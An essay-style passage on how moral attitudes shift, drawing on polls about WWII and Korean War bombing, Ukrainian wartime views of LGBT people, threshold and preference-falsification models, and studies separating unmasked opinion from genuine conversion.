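Some months after the bombings, the National Opinion Research Center (now NORC) asked people what they would have done if the decision had been theirs. 44% would have bombed one city at a time, 23% would have wiped out cities, 26% would have bombed a place with no people and 4% would have refused to use the bomb. So 67% would have bombed cities, compared with the 85% who told Gallup they approved of the bombings. If the polls are comparable, nearly a fifth of Americans approved of the bombings but would not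 have chosen to bomb a city.

British polls are a fairer test because they asked explicitly about civilians and were only six months apart. In October 1940, the British public was evenly divided over "bombing the civilian population of Germany", History News Network reports. By April 1941, 55% approved and 36% disapproved. If the share with no opinion was the same both times, approval rose by about ten points. Most attitudes would take decades to change that much in peacetime. German aircraft were bombing British cities throughout those months, so people who had always believed in retaliation would have become more willing to bomb Germany without any change in their values.

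In July 1943, when defeat was no longer close, most British people still expressed satisfaction on hearing of a heavy raid on a German city. Their support for the bombing did not depend on what the political theorist Michael Walzer calls a "supreme emergency", which he argues can justify breaking the rules of war. In his view, Britain was in one between the retreat from Dunkirk in 1940 and the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

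American opinion also depended on who the enemy was. After Pearl Harbor, two-thirds of Americans favoured the indiscriminate bombing of Japanese cities. Seven months later, half favoured a friendly attitude towards German civilians after the war, while 10% wanted to exterminate Japanese civilians and another 10% wanted to punish and torture them. These answers reflect hatred of the Japanese as well as views about bombing. Valentino attributes some of the hostility to racism and anger over Pearl Harbor.

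### A rule that survived in words

*The Ethics of Bombing Civilians After World War II* (Conway-Lanz, 2014) shows that American leaders rarely defended direct attacks on civilians as legitimate. In 1939, President Roosevelt called the bombing of undefended cities "inhuman barbarism". After American and British aircraft burned Dresden in February 1945, the secretary of war insisted that the policy against terror bombing had not changed. President Truman described Hiroshima as "a Japanese Army base".

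Within months of the start of the Korean War, American officials were applying the term "military target" to far more of North Korean society than they had at first. In June 1950, General MacArthur's orders allowed him to attack "purely military targets" in North Korea. In July, he refused his bomber commander's request to burn five industrial cities. In October, his headquarters rejected a plan to destroy the border city of Sinuiju, which had more than 60,000 people, saying the military situation did not require it. Then Chinese troops entered the war, and in early November the United Nations command began burning cities in enemy hands. American officials still described the raids as attacks on military targets.

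Conway-Lanz concludes that the norm against targeting civilians survived both wars, although it saved few civilians. The evidence of attachment to the norm is better for leaders than for the public. Many Americans may have kept quiet because they knew little about the raids and officials told them the bombing was precise.

Surveys could easily miss a change of this kind. If a pollster had asked in 1950 and again in 1951 whether it was wrong to bomb civilians, the answers might have been identical, even if people had come to accept burning whole cities as an attack on military targets. Stable answers to a general question are therefore weak evidence that people still apply the value in the same way.

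### Seventy years of falling approval

Approval of the atomic bombings fell from 85% in 1945 to 57% in 2005 and 46% in 2015, according to CISAC's *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*. Over the whole period, approval fell by an average of 0.027 in log-odds a year, faster than the average American attitude changes but less than a third of the rate for same-sex marriage. The most recent major poll, by Pew Research Center in 2025, instead asked whether the bombings were justified. Among Americans, 35% said yes, 31% said no and 33% were not sure. With so many unsure, the 35% is not directly comparable with the earlier approval figures.

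Differences in the polls' wording may also explain some of the 11-point drop between 2005 and 2015. Generational replacement can explain little of it. Gallup found that in 2005, 56% of adults under 30 approved, compared with 61% of seniors. If a sixth of adults are replaced in ten years, a five-point gap lowers the average by less than one point.

Valentino repeated Roper's question in 2012 with nearly identical wording.

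| What the United States should have done | 1945 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the two bombs on cities, as it did | 54% | 30% |
| Quickly used many more bombs | 23% | 3% |
| Dropped the first on an unpopulated area | 14% | 30% |
| Used no atomic bombs | 5% | 20% |

In 2012, 18% said they didn't know, far more than in 1945, but this does not account for the change. Among people who chose one of the four options, the share who would have bombed cities without first giving a demonstration fell from 80% to 40%.

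Whether this is a moral change is disputed. Valentino sees some evidence of one but thinks that changes in war itself also matter. American officers have come to believe that killing civilians usually makes the enemy fight harder. Far fewer American soldiers have died in recent wars, so destroying cities to end a war quickly is less tempting. On this account, Americans who judge the bombings today are like the person who still has a limit of two civilian deaths per soldier but no longer hears about wars in which hundreds of thousands of soldiers might be saved.

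Scott Sagan and Valentino ran an experiment that described a war between the United States and Iran in which Americans faced a threat like that of 1945. History News Network reports that about three-fifths of respondents approved of a nuclear attack, and even more approved of a bombing campaign like the one against Tokyo in March 1945. According to CISAC, the Stanford research centre where Sagan works, they concluded that Americans have no ethical taboo against using nuclear weapons or killing enemy civilians, had none in 1945, and want to do whatever is necessary to win and save American lives.

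Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key question from this research with variations and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians. In their view, most Americans would probably oppose doing so in a real war.

Both findings can be true, because people can think an act is wrong and still choose it when the alternative seems worse. Sagan and Valentino's result is the better guide to what Americans would tolerate if they believed that destroying a city would save many of their soldiers, while Carpenter and Montgomery's is better evidence of whether they think it is wrong. In a real war, what people tolerated would depend heavily on what they believed was at stake, and governments would do much to shape those beliefs.

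When YouGov repeated the 1938 question in 2022, agreement had fallen to 71%, though partly because more people had no opinion. The drop makes it less likely that moral progress alone explains why approval of the atomic bombings halved. If growing concern for civilians were the main reason, support for the rule should have held up better.

### Ukrainian attitudes to LGBT people

In Ukraine, a more recent case, war seems to have made people more tolerant of LGBT people. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) polled Ukrainians for the Nash Svit Center, an LGBT rights organisation, in 2016 and every year from 2022. Nash Svit Center's *Ukrainians have dramatically improved their attitude towards LGBT people* (2022) reports the results for 2016 and 2022. Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 70% of Ukrainians believe LGBT people should have equal rights* (2024) and Nash Svit Center's *Attitude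 of Ukrainian society towards LGBTQ people continues to improve* (2024) report those for 2024, and ZMINA's *Without legislative progress, but with growing support* reports those for 2025.

| | 2016 | May 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative attitude to LGBT people | 60.4% | 38.2% | 32.1% | about a third |
| Indifferent | 30.7% | 44.8% | 47.3% | almost half |
| Positive | 3.3% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 18.5% |
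| LGBT people should have the same rights | 33.4% | 63.7% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Support registered partnerships | 4.8% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 29.8% |

Ukrainian support for equal rights for LGBT people rose by 0.21 in log-odds a year between 2016 and 2022, about as fast as churchgoing fell in Quebec in the late 1960s. But few Ukrainians became enthusiastic about LGBT people. Most of those who gave up a negative view seem to have become indifferent. Even among those who still had a negative view in 2024, 51% thought LGBT people should have equal rights.

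#### Wording

In another KIIS survey, conducted in mid-2026 for the organisation Fulcrum UA, 72% of respondents supported equal rights and 54% supported civil partnerships, according to ZMINA's *Over half of Ukrainians support civil partnerships for LGBT+* (2026). Fulcrum's advocacy manager told ZMINA that support for partnerships had stayed between 53% and 56% for several years. That is almost twice the level in the Nash Svit polls.

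The gap comes mainly from the answer options. The Nash Svit polls let people say they are indifferent to partnerships, and 30% did so in 2025. Opposition is nearly the same in both surveys, at 35% in 2025 and 34% in 2026, so they differ only in how they classify people who don't mind. For the same reason, the difference between 78% support for equal rights in 2025 and 72% in 2026 may not be a real decline.

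Figures from before the war varied at least as much. In 2016, KIIS found 33% in favour of equal rights. *The Revolution of Dignity and instrumentalisation of LGBT rights* (Shestakovskyi, Kasianczuk and Trofymenko, 2021) reports a survey of eight regions from the same year that found 60%. That survey offered degrees of agreement, and only 22% agreed fully. Its sample was not nationally representative, which may explain some of the difference. Comparing its 60% with the 72% of 2026 would suggest that attitudes had changed little in ten years.

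#### People whom pollsters could no longer reach

Pollsters in wartime Ukraine can't interview people under Russian occupation and usually can't interview people who have fled abroad. If those people had different views, leaving them out would shift the national average even though nobody had changed their mind.

*Polling during war* (Rickard, Toal and colleagues, 2023) shows how much wartime poll results can depend on who is reached. The researchers surveyed 2,212 Ukrainians face to face in December 2019 and a new sample by telephone in October 2022, including 429 people from the first survey. Support for joining NATO rose 33 points between the full samples, from 44% to 77%, but by an estimated 22 points among people who answered both times. People in Luhansk, Donetsk and Kherson were especially hard to reach again, and support there had been the lowest in 2019, at 16%. Their estimates of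 support in 2022 ranged from 57% to about 90%, depending on what the researchers assumed about the people they could not reach.

People missing from the surveys probably matter less for attitudes to LGBT people. The Nash Svit Center reports no significant difference between regions in 2022, so losing parts of the east and south should not have raised average acceptance much. Women are more accepting than men and made up most of the adults who fled abroad, so their absence may even make Ukraine look less tolerant than it is.

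A rough calculation puts a limit on the effect. Suppose that a fifth of the people in the 2016 survey's population were out of reach by 2022, and that 80% of them had a negative attitude to LGBT people. If nobody had changed their mind, the negative share among the rest would be

(60.4 − 0.2 × 80) / 0.8 = 55.5%

Even if all the missing people had been negative, the figure would have been 50.5%. The actual figure in 2022 was 38.2%, so the missing people cannot explain most of the fall.

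People can also avoid a survey or conceal their views. The 2023 study found no sign that Russian speakers in accessible areas were more likely to refuse an interview. The published version, by Rickard, Toal and Bakke, reports that refusals and skipped questions were related to people's earlier views on NATO. If opponents of NATO also tend to be less tolerant of LGBT people, wartime polls overstate tolerance somewhat.

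#### How much change came before the invasion

Negative attitudes fell 28 points between 2016 and 2024, and 22 points of that fall had come by May 2022, three months after the invasion. The Nash Svit polls have a six-year gap before May 2022, so on their own they don't show whether the change was slow or sudden.

Other polls suggest that attitudes changed little before 2022. Ukrainians' support for treating gay people like everyone else rose slightly between 1991 and 2006 but had fallen by 2016, according to Shestakovskyi and colleagues. About 46% wanted to limit the rights of gay and transgender people in 2016, and 47% in 2018. The share who would not want a gay neighbour was 45% in 2015, 47% in 2017 and 40% in 2018. In Kyiv and four regions, the share with a favourable view of gay men rose from 11% in 2013 to 19% in 2016, but views on their rights hardly changed.

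The sharpest rise appears in polls for the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports democracy abroad. The share of respondents who agreed that LGBT people should have equal rights rose from 29% in December 2021 to 54% in August 2022 (Vaskovska, 2025, *How War Can Catalyse Positive Change for LGBT Rights*). This 25-point rise took eight months, so almost none of it can have come from younger generations replacing older ones.

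But NDI switched from in-person to telephone interviews between the two polls, and NDI (2024) warns against comparing the polls' results directly. NDI also replaced "homosexual people" with "LGBT+ people" in its questions. It tested that change in January 2023 by giving each version to half of a sample, and the answers did not differ significantly. No similar test separates the effect of telephone interviews from that of the war.

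Opinion probably changed quickly in 2022, by less than 25 points, and more slowly afterwards. The switch to telephone interviews can't explain the later rise in support for equal rights, from 63.7% in 2022 to 78.1% in 2025. Some of the change between 2018 and 2021 may have gone unrecorded.

### Whether Ukrainians were distancing themselves from Russia

Vladimir Putin presented the invasion of Ukraine partly as a defence of traditional values against Western attitudes when he announced it, according to TIME's *How Putin Inadvertently Boosted Support for LGBT Rights in Ukraine*. A popular explanation for the growth in support is that Ukrainians came to see homophobia as Russian and rejected it. Vaskovska found this theme in 210 media articles and publications by civil society groups, along with praise for LGBT soldiers and appeals to Ukraine's European future. This suggests that Ukrainians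 often encountered the argument, but doesn't show that it changed their minds.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Poland, where most people also oppose Russia's war. Ayoub, Page and Whitt (2025) ran an experiment there in July 2023, reported in *Anti-LGBTIQ rhetoric and electoral outcomes under the shadow of war*. Reading about President Andrzej Duda's statements against LGBT people had no effect on respondents' support for either main party. When the text also linked his statements to Putin's justification for the war, support shifted towards the opposition. Association with a hated enemy can therefore make such rhetoric politically damaging. But the experiment measured support for parties, and people may punish a politician for sounding like Putin without becoming more tolerant.

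Some of the Ukrainian evidence doesn't fit the explanation well. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and backed a war in eastern Ukraine, and pro-Russian media were already portraying Europe as "Gayropa". Yet opinion on gay people's rights had barely moved by 2018. In 2016, 36% of people affected by the war in the east were favourable to gay men, compared with 19% of others. But the survey included only about 50 people affected by the war, and many of them may have been supporters of the 2013–14 pro-European protests, who were more tolerant anyway.

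Differences between churches only partly fit the idea that rejecting Russia leads people to support same-sex partnerships. In the 2026 survey, 44% of members of the Ukrainian Orthodox Church, which has historical ties to Moscow, supported such partnerships, compared with 56% in the independent Orthodox Church of Ukraine. But only 46% of Greek Catholics did, although their church is strongest in the west, where people have long been least sympathetic to Russia. Rejecting Russia is therefore not enough to make people support same-sex partnerships.

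LGBT soldiers may have changed some minds by sharing the burden of defending the country. In 2024, 68% of Ukrainians viewed their participation positively. However, in the 2026 survey, 57% supported allowing partnerships so that LGBT service members would have equal social protection, only three points more than supported partnerships in general. Evidence on whether serving alongside LGBT soldiers increases tolerance is inconsistent. Nash Svit Center counted soldiers and police among the most tolerant groups in 2022, while *What Shapes Acceptance During War?* (Myslytska, 2025) found military personnel more sceptical than others in the combined data for 2022 to 2024.

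The hope of joining the European Union is another possible cause. Support for membership rose from between 50% and 60% before the invasion to more than 90% afterwards, according to NDI. *Ukrainians are ready for tough reforms on road to EU* (Mukhina, 2026) reports a survey in which 74% would back even unpopular reforms required for membership, but only 57% would if the reforms clashed with Ukraine's cultural traditions.

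Some people may also have changed only what they say. In its report on the 2022 survey, Nash Svit Center described the 11% who objected to LGBT people defending the country as a "fifth column" of Moscow. If disapproval can make someone sound like a traitor, fewer people will admit to it in a telephone interview. None of the Ukrainian surveys measures how much this affected the answers.

In Russia, the war may have had the opposite effect. In a survey by two Russian LGBT organisations, 83% of LGBT respondents said society had become more homophobic since the invasion, according to Worldcrunch's *New Survey Of LGBTQ+ Russians Finds Steep Rise In Homophobia*. This is consistent with each country defining itself against the other, though the survey measured respondents' impressions rather than Russian public opinion.

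The explanation based on Russia is therefore plausible, since it fits the timing in 2022 and has some experimental support in Poland, but the earlier stability and the differences between churches suggest that other things matter too. Ukrainian law has changed less than opinion. Parliament has still not passed either civil partnership bill, the first of which dates from March 2023. ZMINA's *Civil society groups highlight lack of progress on LGBTQI+ rights in Ukraine* (2026) reports that monitors recorded 60 incidents of homophobia, transphobia or other rights violations in 2025, down from 75 in 2024.

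### Married women's work

American polls on married women's employment show how quickly a wartime exception can disappear. In the late 1930s, only about one in five Americans approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. In 1942, with millions of men joining the armed forces, a majority said that married women should work in war industries. In 1945, when pollsters asked again about a wife whose husband could support her, still only about one in five approved.

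The wartime question was about the country's need for workers, while the older one was about a woman's proper role when no such need existed. People could support women's war work without changing their view of marriage, and apparently most did. Approval on the older question reached about two-thirds by the early 1970s. The war may have contributed by giving more women experience of paid work, but the 1945 polls show no immediate change in attitude.

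### Competition between states as a pressure on values

War, the most severe form of competition between states, puts pressure on any moral rule that seems to make defeat more likely. In the Korean War, for example, American commanders kept to limits on bombing as long as they expected to win within them, then dropped those limits within days of a serious setback. The British and American publics likewise accepted attacks on cities after enemies had attacked their countries.

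Competition can also strengthen rules against harming civilians. In 1950, Truman and his secretary of state restricted the first air strikes on North Korea because they feared provoking the Soviet Union. According to Conway-Lanz, Soviet propaganda condemning American bombing gave Washington a reason to keep insisting that it spared civilians. If Valentino is right about American officers, many now favour restraint partly because they think brutality loses wars.

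A state that needs allies has a further reason to adopt their values, or at least their laws. Shestakovskyi and colleagues note that Ukraine's parliament banned workplace discrimination based on sexual orientation in 2015, probably because of pressure from the European Union and campaigners. Public opinion on gay people's rights hardly changed in the next three years. It moved in the same direction as the law only after the full-scale invasion, when most Ukrainians came to see their survival as tied to the West.

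All these pressures act on people who are already alive, by changing what they fear, whom they admire and what they think a rule will make them lose. They can therefore work much faster than competitive selection, in which some values spread because the states that hold them win.

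## When private doubts become public: thresholds and sudden shifts

Ukrainians' answers to questions about LGBT people changed within months in 2022, but some respondents may have changed only what they were willing to say. People usually revise a moral opinion over years, as they meet new people and hear new arguments. But someone who has kept an opinion quiet for a decade can voice it as soon as it seems safe. Each person who speaks makes it seem safer for others, so public opinion can appear to shift within weeks when hardly anyone has changed their mind.

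### The crowd of a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the standard account of this process. A person's *threshold* is the share of others who must act or speak before that person does too. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. Granovetter's main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as more people join, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no decision that depends on how many others have already made it, such as going on strike or voting for a candidate.

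Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person at 0 breaks a window. The person at 1 then joins in, those two bring in the person at 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person at 0 still breaks a window, but nobody will join a lone rioter, and the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable people with one troublemaker among them.

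In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Nobody's opinion changes at any step. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. By his equation, a standard deviation of 12 gives a riot of about four people, and a standard deviation of 13 gives a riot of nearly everyone. A poll that measured only the average could not tell these crowds apart.

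Real crowds are probably less sensitive than this to small differences in thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave reduces that sensitivity, which makes the outcome easier to predict. In the altered crowd, for example, someone with a threshold of 2 might join the lone rioter on impulse, which would be enough to set off everyone else.

### Preference falsification and the revolutions of 1989

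*Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. Social pressure can lead people to publicly state views they don't privately hold, which is called *preference falsification*. In Kuran's model, people choosing a side in public weigh the benefit to their reputation, which is greater if the side already has many supporters, against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny.

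A simple version shows where thresholds come from. Let x be someone's private preference, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let S be the share of people they expect to back the opposition in public. If reputation and honesty matter equally, and each grows in a straight line, then

value of backing the government = (1 − S) + (1 − x)

value of backing the opposition = S + x

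Joining the opposition is the better choice when S is greater than 1 − x. Someone with an x of 0.8 will speak out once they expect more than 20% of people to speak out, while someone at 0.6 will wait until they expect more than 40%. Growing discontent therefore lowers people's thresholds, though these people may look as loyal as before. If one person in Granovetter's altered crowd grows slightly angrier and their threshold drops from 2 to 1, the number of rioters rises from 1 to 100.

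Kuran's historical cases show that even informed people badly misjudged such situations. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, was still telling close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that people his age would die before the revolution came to Russia.

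Kuran presented this theory at a conference in March 1988. The next year, communist governments collapsed across Eastern Europe, and again almost nobody had expected it. East Germany had seen no mass demonstrations since 1953, when the authorities violently suppressed a revolt. According to *Why did the East Germans rebel?*, people in Leipzig marched on thirteen Mondays in a row from 25 September 1989. More than 300,000 turned out on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

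Kuran argues that many East Europeans had long disliked their governments but hid it, which made those governments look invincible even to the people who disliked them. Once Soviet troops seemed unlikely to intervene, and one march after another ended without shooting, protest looked less dangerous.

The Leipzig marches fit this account well, but they are a weak test of it. Nobody had measured East Germans' thresholds beforehand, and people who joined late had good reason to say afterwards that they had always been opponents. Some may have turned against the government only that autumn. The theory also implies that such revolutions will continue to surprise people, so a failure to predict one is not evidence against it.

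### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

In an experiment, researchers can set the number of dissenters. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups. In each round, group members paired off at random, and each typed a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

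The researchers then added confederates, who used one new name no matter what their partners did. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of only 6% of the others were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

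A quarter can be enough because people see only a small sample of what others do. Each person meets one partner per round, and Centola and colleagues assume that people remember about the last 12 rounds and pick the name that has come up most. The chance that someone has met confederates in more than half of 12 rounds rises from about 0.4% when confederates are 20% of the group to about 1.4% when they are 25%. Anyone who switches then exposes others to the new name, so the minority grows.

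Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. Earlier estimates, from simulations and from studies of women in organisations, ranged from 10% to 40%. The participants also had no attachment to either name and were paid to agree, whereas someone with religious objections to a new norm has reasons to resist it. In the researchers' model, a bias towards the old convention raises the required minority only slightly, but they did not test this on people.

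The share of supporters in a poll can overstate the size of a committed minority. Gallup found 27% support for same-sex marriage in 1996, but most of those people were not raising the subject with everyone they met. A committed minority also need not be sincere. The confederates in the experiment by Centola and colleagues had no preference for the new name they promoted. Centola and colleagues suggest that governments could use the same method online, and mention research on people whom the Chinese government pays to steer discussions on social media.

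### What Saudi men believed about other men

People can also hide an opinion that most others share. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how the rest of their session had answered. About three-quarters underestimated how many others agreed, although the average man knew half of the others in the room.

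The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Three to five months later, the researchers called to ask what the wives had done. In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company told a randomly chosen group of women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. It then offered all of the roughly 300 women in the experiment a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in person in shopping malls for 20% more pay.

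| Outcome | Not told | Told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Husband chose the job-matching service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Woman chose the job outside the home | 18% | 33% |
| Woman turned up to do it | 15% | 26% |

The extra sign-ups came from men who had guessed too low. Telling the others the true figure made no difference, as one would expect if men signed up because they had corrected their beliefs about other men. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again, so a few may have changed their own views rather than simply learned that other men shared them. The effect on whether wives actually had jobs was too small for the study to detect.

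*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* repeated the questions with male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh and largely confirmed the underestimation. The pattern differed markedly on questions about how women's work affects the family. Someone may think women should be allowed to work and still believe that children suffer when their mothers do, so the 87% does not show that most men had no reservations.

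The same kind of mistake can sustain a norm that most people reject. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research showing that in 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. In their own Saudi surveys, men who rarely discussed whether women should work misjudged others' views much more than men who often discussed it.

### Court rulings and perceived norms

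A prominent court ruling can change people's impressions of what others think. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested this on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision to legalize same-sex marriage nationwide (*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, 2017). They questioned the same 1,063 people several times between March and late July 2015. Their own opinions did not change, but immediately after the ruling, both liberals and conservatives gave higher estimates of how many other Americans supported same-sex marriage.

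The size of this jump is uncertain. The research team's *Behavioral Scientist* article, "The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?", describes it as twice the increase in personal support over the previous 15 years. That can hardly be right, since personal support rose by 16 points between 2003 and 2013 alone, which would imply a jump of about 30 points. The article also describes the jump as twice as large as a later shift in perceived opinion on abortion. Published estimates of a similar shift on abortion range from 2 to 2.5 points, which suggests the jump was closer to 5 points than 30.

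Tankard and Paluck also ran an experiment with more than 1,600 people before the ruling, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some participants read that the Court would probably rule for same-sex marriage, others that it probably would not. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage. They were also more favourable towards it themselves, as Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* reports. But in the panel only perceived norms changed, and Tankard and Paluck found the same pattern in separate data comparing different people. The panel is better evidence about real rulings, because people who have just read a persuasive article may go along with it briefly.

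In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, by Clark, Paluck and colleagues, compared survey answers from before and after the decision, using a panel and separate cross-sections. Estimates of how many Americans thought abortion should be legal rose by 2.4 points in the panel and 2.0 in the cross-sections, against the direction of the ruling. Personal support for legal abortion did not change significantly in the panel and rose by 2.6 points in the cross-sections. Clark and colleagues think people based their estimates on the protests and polls they had seen in the news rather than on the ruling itself. The celebrations after the 2015 same-sex marriage ruling may also have influenced people's estimates of public opinion.

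Personal attitudes may follow a change in the law over several years. A study of nearly a million survey responses over 12 years found that anti-gay bias fell twice as fast in states after they legalized same-sex marriage, according to Inverse. The decline was sharper where states had legalized it themselves, according to McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*. But a state where attitudes are about to change quickly is also more likely to change its law, so the law may not have caused all of the later decline.

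### Slow change, then fast

If people go along with what they take to be the majority view, pressure to conform should delay a change at first and speed it up later. In *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast*, Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart (2017) apply this idea to individual-choice norms, their term for acceptance of gender equality, divorce, abortion and homosexuality. They use the two-phase account from Inglehart's *Cultural Evolution*, in which slow generational change gives way to fast change once the new norms seem dominant. Supporters who used to keep quiet then speak up, and opponents fall silent. The researchers estimate a delay of forty to fifty years between the security that Western countries reached after the Second World War and changes such as the legalization of same-sex marriage.

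Their evidence comes from surveys in 80 countries between 1981 and 2014. *Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel, 2015) reports related figures, with attitudes measured on scales from 0 to 1. In eleven rich societies, acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce rose by 0.20 between 1981 and 2008. Support for personal autonomy rose by 0.18, support for giving people more say by 0.12, and support for gender equality by 0.10.

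These figures support only part of the theory. Sexual norms did change fastest, but gender equality, which should also have changed quickly, changed least, perhaps because support for it was already higher. Personal autonomy, which isn't one of the individual-choice norms, changed almost as fast as sexual norms. The figures are also totals over 27 years, so they cannot show whether the change sped up during that time.

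A view whose log-odds rise at a constant rate follows an S-shaped curve in percentage points, so slow-then-fast change does not by itself establish a tipping point. A better test is whether the log-odds rise faster once supporters are in the majority. In the GSS, the log-odds of supporting same-sex marriage rose by 0.086 a year from 1988 to 2010, when support stood at 46%, and by 0.105 a year from 2010 to 2018, when it reached two-thirds. The rate increased, as expected with a tipping point, but the difference is small enough to be sampling error.

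The timing of conversion in the United States is harder to reconcile with the theory. Adults of all ages began to grow more accepting of homosexuality around 1992, when about three-quarters of Americans still called gay sex always wrong, so a new national majority cannot have caused the change. Inglehart and colleagues could reply that people respond to the majority among their friends and coworkers, which may change long before the national one. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test unless researchers measure opinion in those circles separately.

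It would count clearly against the theory if change within generations, measured in log-odds, were no faster in countries where supporters are a majority than in countries where they are a minority. The theory can also be tested by comparing anonymous answers with open ones. If pressure to conform reverses, a new norm should have more support in anonymous answers than in open ones before the tipping point, and less afterwards. Equal support in both kinds of answer throughout would also count clearly against the theory, because it would mean that conformity had little effect on what people said, although it might still have changed what they thought.

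### Telling unmasking from conversion

When people begin to say what they already thought, they are revealing their views rather than changing them, and the two produce different patterns in survey data.

| Evidence | Unmasking | Conversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous answers before the shift | Already near the new level | Near the old level |
| Anonymous answers during the shift | Hardly move | Move along with open answers |
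| Guesses about others' opinions beforehand | Far from what people privately think | May be accurate |

Anonymity alone may not reassure people, so researchers also use *list experiments*. They show one group a list of, say, four political positions and ask how many each person supports, but not which ones. They show another group the same list plus the sensitive position. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.9, about 80% of people support the sensitive position, though nobody has revealed their own answer. Bursztyn and colleagues did this in their national survey of about 1,500 Saudi men. They estimated that 80% supported women working outside the home, compared with 82% who said so when asked directly, so there was no sign that men were exaggerating their support.

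List experiments can detect widespread concealment, but they are too imprecise to detect a small amount. With 750 people in each group, and answers that typically differ from the average by one position, the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

Wrong guesses about others' opinions are also hard to interpret, because people may be slow to notice that opinion has changed. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation in Saudi Arabia, where a 2010–11 survey had already found 79% support among men aged 18 to 35. By 2018, they had had at least seven years to notice.

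By these tests, conditions in Saudi Arabia were right for hidden views on women's work to become public. The rise in American support for same-sex marriage looks mainly like people changing their minds, because implicit bias also fell and members of a panel changed their answers over years. It is unclear whether the Ukrainian shift of 2022 was a change in what people believed or in what they were willing to say, because none of the surveys there included a list experiment.

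Unmasking can be very fast, but the number of people who were hiding their views limits its size. If 30% of a population openly support a change and another 20% support it privately, unmasking can raise open support to 50% at most. Any further rise must come from conversion, new generations or opponents who now pretend to support the change.

When private opinions become public, they can transform how people live, even if no opinions change. Saudi women applied for more jobs after their husbands learned what other men thought about women working, and East Germans brought down a state. Politicians and employers respond to the opinions they hear, and children grow up with the norms that adults express. But people who have only changed what they say can fall silent again just as quickly. Kuran thinks this is a major reason why revolutionary governments repress even people who risked their lives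 for the revolution, since their leaders remember how fast support for the old regime disappeared.

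## Whether people change for good

People who sincerely change their minds can also change them back. To find out whether a change lasts, researchers need at least three observations: one before the change, one after it and one later still. For individuals, these are three interviews in a panel survey. For a society, the third observation is most useful if it comes after the original pressure has gone, for example because a war has ended, a regime has fallen or a party's leaders have changed their message.

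### Two models of a changed answer

Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a statement at 2 out of 5 in one interview and at 4 two years later. If she has changed her mind, the best guess for her next answer is 4. But if she has a steady view of about 3, and happened to answer low the first time and high the second, the best guess is 3.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turn these possibilities into two models:

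active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ

Here yₜ is a person's answer at time t, and vₜ is whatever influenced it at that moment, from a news story to a misread question. In the first model, each influence carries over into every later answer. In the second, the person has a *settled disposition*, U, an outlook they formed by early adulthood and return to after temporary changes.

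Two interviews can't distinguish the models, because both allow the second answer to differ from the first. With a third interview, researchers can estimate

expected answer 3 = α + β × [φ × answer 2 + (1 − φ) × answer 1]

If people have settled dispositions, their first two answers predict the third equally well, and φ is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and φ rises towards 1. Another number, β, measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. It is 0 if people answer at random.

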